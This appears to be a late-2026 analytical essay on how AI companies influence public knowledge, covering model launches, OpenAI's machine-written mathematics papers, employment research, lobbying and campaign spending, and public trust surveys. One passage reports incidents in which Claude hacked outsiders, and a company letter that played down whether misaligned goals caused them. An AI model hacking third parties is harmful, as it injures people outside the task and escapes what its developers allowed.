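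Astra's result is still impressive. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, calls the result great in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He also complains that enthusiasts got to try the model before launch and sceptics didn't. Who gets early access affects what the public reads on the first day, when interest is greatest.

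Claims about the pace of progress also depend on what a company lets outsiders see. In November AP observed that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies. METR's study inside Anthropic, which estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, was an exception. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work that is harder to grade.

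### Hundreds of mathematics papers

In September OpenAI claimed a major result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A leading mathematician then said he had for some time been using the company's AI to work towards a solution, which raised the same worry about credit as the enzyme case. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind the claim. According to The Next Web, many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

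Lean is very good at catching gaps in reasoning. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If 3% of all the manuscripts had a fatal gap, about 22 would be wrong, and readers couldn't tell which ones from the titles.

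Human checking is slow. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of referees spent years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain. Hales and his colleagues completed a formal proof in 2014. The total of 722 for OpenAI's papers counts what the model wrote, and mathematicians will need much longer to establish how many are correct and useful.

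### Jobs

In December 2025 WIRED reported a dispute about OpenAI's research on how AI affects employment. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company in September. In a parting message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon responded in an internal memo that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world must also build solutions. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the economics team did rigorous work, including on possible disruption, and that its scope had grown since OpenAI hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

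OpenAI's published papers can't settle this complaint, because it concerns studies that the company didn't publish or didn't begin, and outsiders can't count those. In 2023 OpenAI researchers helped write a study estimating that language models could affect at least half of the tasks of about 19% of American workers. In September 2025 Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published a large study of how people use ChatGPT, which found that most conversations were unrelated to work. That research was useful, but also comfortable for the company. OpenAI could partly answer the complaint by announcing each project at the start, so that people would notice if the results never appeared.

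Anthropic has published more about disruption. Its Economic Index, which began in February 2025, classifies conversations with Claude by the type of work involved. The first report found that people used Claude to assist them in 57% of cases and to do the task for them in 43%. A September 2025 report on businesses that build Claude into their own software found that Claude did the task for them in 77% of cases. These figures cover one company's product, and Claude does the classifying. They don't measure job losses, since a firm that automates a task might dismiss someone or give that person other work.

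Anthropic has also published economic scenarios, which Amodei linked to in his September essay when he listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks. In an earlier paper, from October 2025, the company sorted policy ideas by how severe the disruption might be. It said that grants for training workers would make sense in nearly any case, while moderate disruption might call for taxes on AI use and severe disruption might call for national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Scenarios are hard to prove wrong because they depend on an assumed pace of change.

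Amodei's own forecast is easier to test. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was then just over 4%, in a labour force of roughly 170 million:

*additional unemployed = 170 million × (0.10 to 0.20 − 0.04) ≈ 10 to 27 million people*

Economists at Stanford found later that year that employment had fallen among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to others. The decline fits the direction of his warning but is far smaller than what he described.

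Critics say such warnings serve Anthropic's interests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and suggested that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. The warnings could also help sell Claude, since an employer who hears that it could do half of an office's junior work may want to buy it. Amodei acknowledges that his company's warnings have led to accusations of hype.

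The accusation of marketing is plausible, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, and it would also apply to more cheerful accounts. In their June 2026 plan, Altman and Pachocki compared AI to the arrival of electricity and never mentioned unemployment, though they wrote that OpenAI doesn't want to automate everything. They said that by the end of the 20th century average income had risen by about 50% after inflation, partly because of electricity. That figure is probably much too low, since American income per person more than quadrupled between 1929 and 2000. The mistake understates electricity's benefits, so it can hardly be propaganda, but it suggests that nobody checked the number carefully.

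Forecasts of benefits deserve the same scrutiny as forecasts of harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. The enzyme system shows how much work remains after finding a promising pattern in DNA. Researchers still need laboratory work to learn what the pattern does, and a treatment would then need years of trials.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies also try to influence what lawmakers think about these subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in Washington in 2025, according to their federal disclosures. Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying across all subjects. Much more money has gone into elections, through groups that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

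| Main source of money | Group | Amount reported by early 2026 | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and others | Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | One national framework instead of differing state laws |
| Meta | Its own groups for state elections | About $65 million planned | State politicians who favour the AI industry |
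| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million given in February 2026 | Candidates of both parties who support AI safeguards |

The first two groups had nearly ten times what Anthropic gave, though Public First Action also sought money from others. These figures predate most of the November 2026 midterm campaign, so the final totals were presumably higher.

The donations by Brockman, OpenAI's president, were personal, but they are awkward for the company. Leading the Future, which he helped fund, first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and endorsed some state bills. A donor could consistently want a national law and oppose state ones, but defeating the sponsors of state laws before Congress has passed anything leaves fewer rules of any kind.

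Anthropic's donation fits its public position better, but its lobbying has drawn criticism. After its draft bill leaked in October, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. He said some of Amodei's newer ideas about pacing weren't ready for that, and that the company wanted to override state laws only narrowly. Thezvi replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people normally take the bill a company circulates to be what it is asking for. If so, Anthropic asked Congress for less than Amodei called for in his essays.

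The campaigner Nathan Calvin raised a related case. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders resulted from a misconfiguration and weren't evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from this claim. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made, including delaying a model, supporting SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for its principles, but they don't explain why its letter was more reassuring than the facts allowed.

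### What the public knows and whom it trusts

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey, conducted in 2024, of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts.

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
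| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

Nobody knows yet whether the experts or the public are right about jobs, and many of the experts work on AI for a living, so the gap in the first two rows is not evidence of public ignorance. The two groups largely agree about the companies, which suggests that more technical knowledge may not produce more trust in them.

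A larger 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but around half said they knew little about it, and only about four in ten had received any training. People had more confidence in universities and healthcare institutions than in governments or technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest. A company that people don't trust to use AI well will probably also struggle to be trusted to explain it.

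There appears to be no published study showing that companies' reports improve public understanding. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Downloads then rose somewhat, which suggests that developers found the cards useful or reassuring, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone understood the models better.

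Such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to read a company's launch page, a short summary of the system card, or nothing. Immediately afterward and again a month later, they would ask factual questions, such as whether the new model had become worse at refusing harmful requests. If readers of the launch page did no better than people who had read nothing, or became more confident without becoming more accurate, the company would know that publishing information wasn't enough to inform people.

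A company that teaches the public about AI might not like the results. Stephanie Tully and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025 that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, partly because it seems magical to them. Their finding is mostly a correlation, so it doesn't prove that teaching people about AI would make them less receptive. But it gives developers a commercial reason to prefer that the public be impressed by AI rather than understand it.
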